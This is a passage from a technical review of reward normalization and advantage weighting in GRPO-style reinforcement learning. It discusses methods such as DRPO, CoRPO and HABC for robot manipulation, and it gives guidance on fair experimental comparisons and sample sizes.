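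*BalCapRL* (2026) argues for separate normalization by proving that ordinary GRPO gives the same advantage to attempts with the same total reward, whatever combination of rewards produced it. But attempts with equal totals should have equal advantages if the designer chose the weights to express a trade-off. The stronger argument is that separate normalization keeps the quality reward from dominating when attempts tie on success.

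Separate normalization can still magnify noise. If four successes have qualities between 0.500 and 0.503, their normalized qualities are again between −1.34 and +1.34. The weight limits the effect, but the update still depends on differences that may be smaller than the measurement error. *ERR+* has a similar weakness because it compares each answer's length with the spread of lengths in its group. A designer could avoid this by dividing by a fixed quantity instead of the group's spread, such as the smallest difference in clearance that matters in use.

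### Changing what each attempt is compared with

Another remedy compares successes only with other successes. In DRPO, a separate term makes failures less likely, and each success of quality *q* has a weight of exp(*q* ÷ λ) divided by the average of that value over all successes. With λ = 0.5, qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of 0.50, 0.74, 1.11 and 1.65. The policy still learns from the worst success, but less than from the others.

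With a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average answer from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lost 2.6% of its accuracy. A method that penalized length without separating successes from failures cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lost 7.1%. Li and colleagues compared each method with its own version without a length penalty, which makes the comparison fairer. The two methods still used different optimizers, so separating successes from failures may not explain the whole difference.

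*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also compares length only among correct answers, then multiplies the result by the share of answers that are correct. This reduces the effect of length on difficult questions, where a correct answer of any length is valuable. When every answer is correct, the share is one and the length term is not reduced, so the designer still needs to give that term a small weight.

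Rewards that grade failures create the opposite problem, because GRPO can encourage a failure that is merely better than the rest of its group. Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, studied this with ordinal rewards, which rank results on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. They trained a model to rate pairs of computer programs and found that 18% of the attempts in an early batch were failures with a positive advantage. Their method, CoRPO, changes the baseline to

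the larger of the group's mean reward and the lowest reward that counts as correct

A failure then never has a positive advantage, though a near miss has a less negative one than a bad failure. For a reward based on STL robustness, the natural threshold is 0. Once the group's mean passes the threshold, the method compares attempts with the mean again. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, differences in quality can still dominate the advantages among successes.

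Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell from 87.1% to 83.2% when the correct program came first and stayed at 86.3% when it came second. It rose by 2.3 to 6.2 points on three of the four tests with unfamiliar kinds of problem and didn't change on the fourth. A simpler version that always used the correctness threshold as the baseline beat GRPO by 1.2 to 14 points on all four of those tests. The test sets contained only 98 to 196 examples, and Garg and Venkatesh don't report how much results varied between training runs.

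Quality scores can also weight the steps within an attempt instead of entering the comparison between attempts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained an agent to fix programs that didn't compile. The reward was 0 if the patch still didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled, and 1 if a judge model also found it equivalent to a known repair. The judge then scored every step of the attempts that compiled. These scores determined how strongly each step affected the update, but left each attempt's advantage unchanged. Adding them raised accuracy from 48% to 53% and reduced the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0. Applied to the late catch, this approach could credit the catch more than the bad grip. It could not directly make the policy prefer a steady placement to a late catch, because both attempts would have the same advantage.

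### Hierarchical Advantage Weighting

In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also score individual steps, but they learn the scores from pass-or-fail outcomes. Their method, HABC, trains two estimates. The first is viability, written *p*, which is another name for recoverability. The second is efficiency, which predicts how many steps remain and is trained only on successful segments.

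Each step then has two advantages:

viability advantage = log-odds of success after the step − log-odds before it

efficiency advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − 1

The log-odds are log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which keeps differences visible when *p* is close to 1. HABC combines the two advantages into a weight between 0 and 2:

weight = 1 + tanh[(1 − *p*) × viability advantage + *p* × efficiency advantage]

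A step's weight depends mostly on whether it made success more likely when success is doubtful, and mostly on whether it saved time when success is already likely. The policy imitates the steps of successful attempts in proportion to their weights and ignores failed attempts. It also imitates human demonstrations and corrections. If a person takes over during an attempt, only the part after the last takeover counts as the policy's own success or failure, so the policy gets no credit for the mistake that led to the takeover.

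HABC gives success priority over speed, but it doesn't reliably penalize risk. When a catch raises viability from 0.2 to 0.95 and the predicted time falls at the normal rate, the weight is almost 2, compared with about 0.26 for a step that makes no progress at a viability of 0.95. A slip from a safe state is harder to detect. If viability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the viability advantage of −4.6 is multiplied by only 0.01, so the weight is still 0.95 unless the predicted time also rises. Since the time estimate is trained only on successes, it may barely change after a slip that leads to either a quick catch or a failure.

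Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks with a real two-armed robot: putting a marker in a soft pouch and zipping it, opening a paper bag and inserting a bottle, and packing three items into a drawstring bag. Each task started with 200 demonstrations. Training then ran in rounds of 100 attempts, and people completed about half of the failed ones. The researchers ran 50 trials per policy.

| Result | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
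|---|---|---|---|
| Success after imitation alone | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| Success after initial HABC training | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| Best success after further rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |
| Frames saved by the efficiency estimate | 55 | 162 | 32 |

The second row is the fairest measure of the method because the competing online methods had the same training budget. HABC did better than all of them on every task. The higher figures in the third row came after more rounds and after the researchers had also begun to weight the human corrections. With 50 trials, a success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%.

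The last row compares HABC with a version that used only viability. Adding the efficiency estimate shortened successful attempts on all three tasks, and the full method also had the higher success rate, so the added speed doesn't seem to have reduced reliability. But the averages cover only successful trials, and the two policies may have succeeded from different starting positions. Fang and colleagues show examples in which the trained robot recovered from a failed grasp or a dropped object, but they didn't measure recovery rates or disturb the robot.

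### What a fair comparison needs

A test of a margin term should change only that term. The policies should start from the same network and use the same optimizer, number of attempts and tuning effort. One comparison policy should train on success alone. Another should train on success with disturbances, using the same total amount of simulation, because disturbances may produce robustness without a margin term. A third could receive a random bonus in place of the margin score, to check whether any benefit comes just from breaking ties.

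Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, show how much experimental controls can change a conclusion. They asked a language model to write reward functions for small puzzles, then revise them after seeing how training went. On one task, revision raised the success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%, but the revision prompts also contained advice about common reward mistakes that the original prompt lacked. When the researchers included the same advice in both the original and revision prompts and ran ten training seeds for each of three language models on two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false positive.

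Success and margin should be reported separately, since a combined score could hide the choice between the brisk and gentle methods. Average margin among successes can also mislead, because a policy that fails on every difficult layout is averaged only over its easy successes. A better measure is the share of all attempts that succeed with a margin of at least *d*, plotted for several values of *d*. At *d* = 0 this is the ordinary success rate, and the rest of the curve shows how many of those successes have larger margins.

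The test should also include disturbances that neither the reward nor the training used, each at several strengths, to show whether the margin term delays failure or only improves the margin score.

Smaller expected effects take more trials to detect. Detecting a rise in success from 90% to 95%, for example, takes about 430 trials per policy for an 80% chance of a significant result. Even with thousands of trials of one trained policy, researchers can't tell whether the method would work again, because a second training run might produce a different policy. They therefore need to repeat the whole training process with several random seeds and compare the results.
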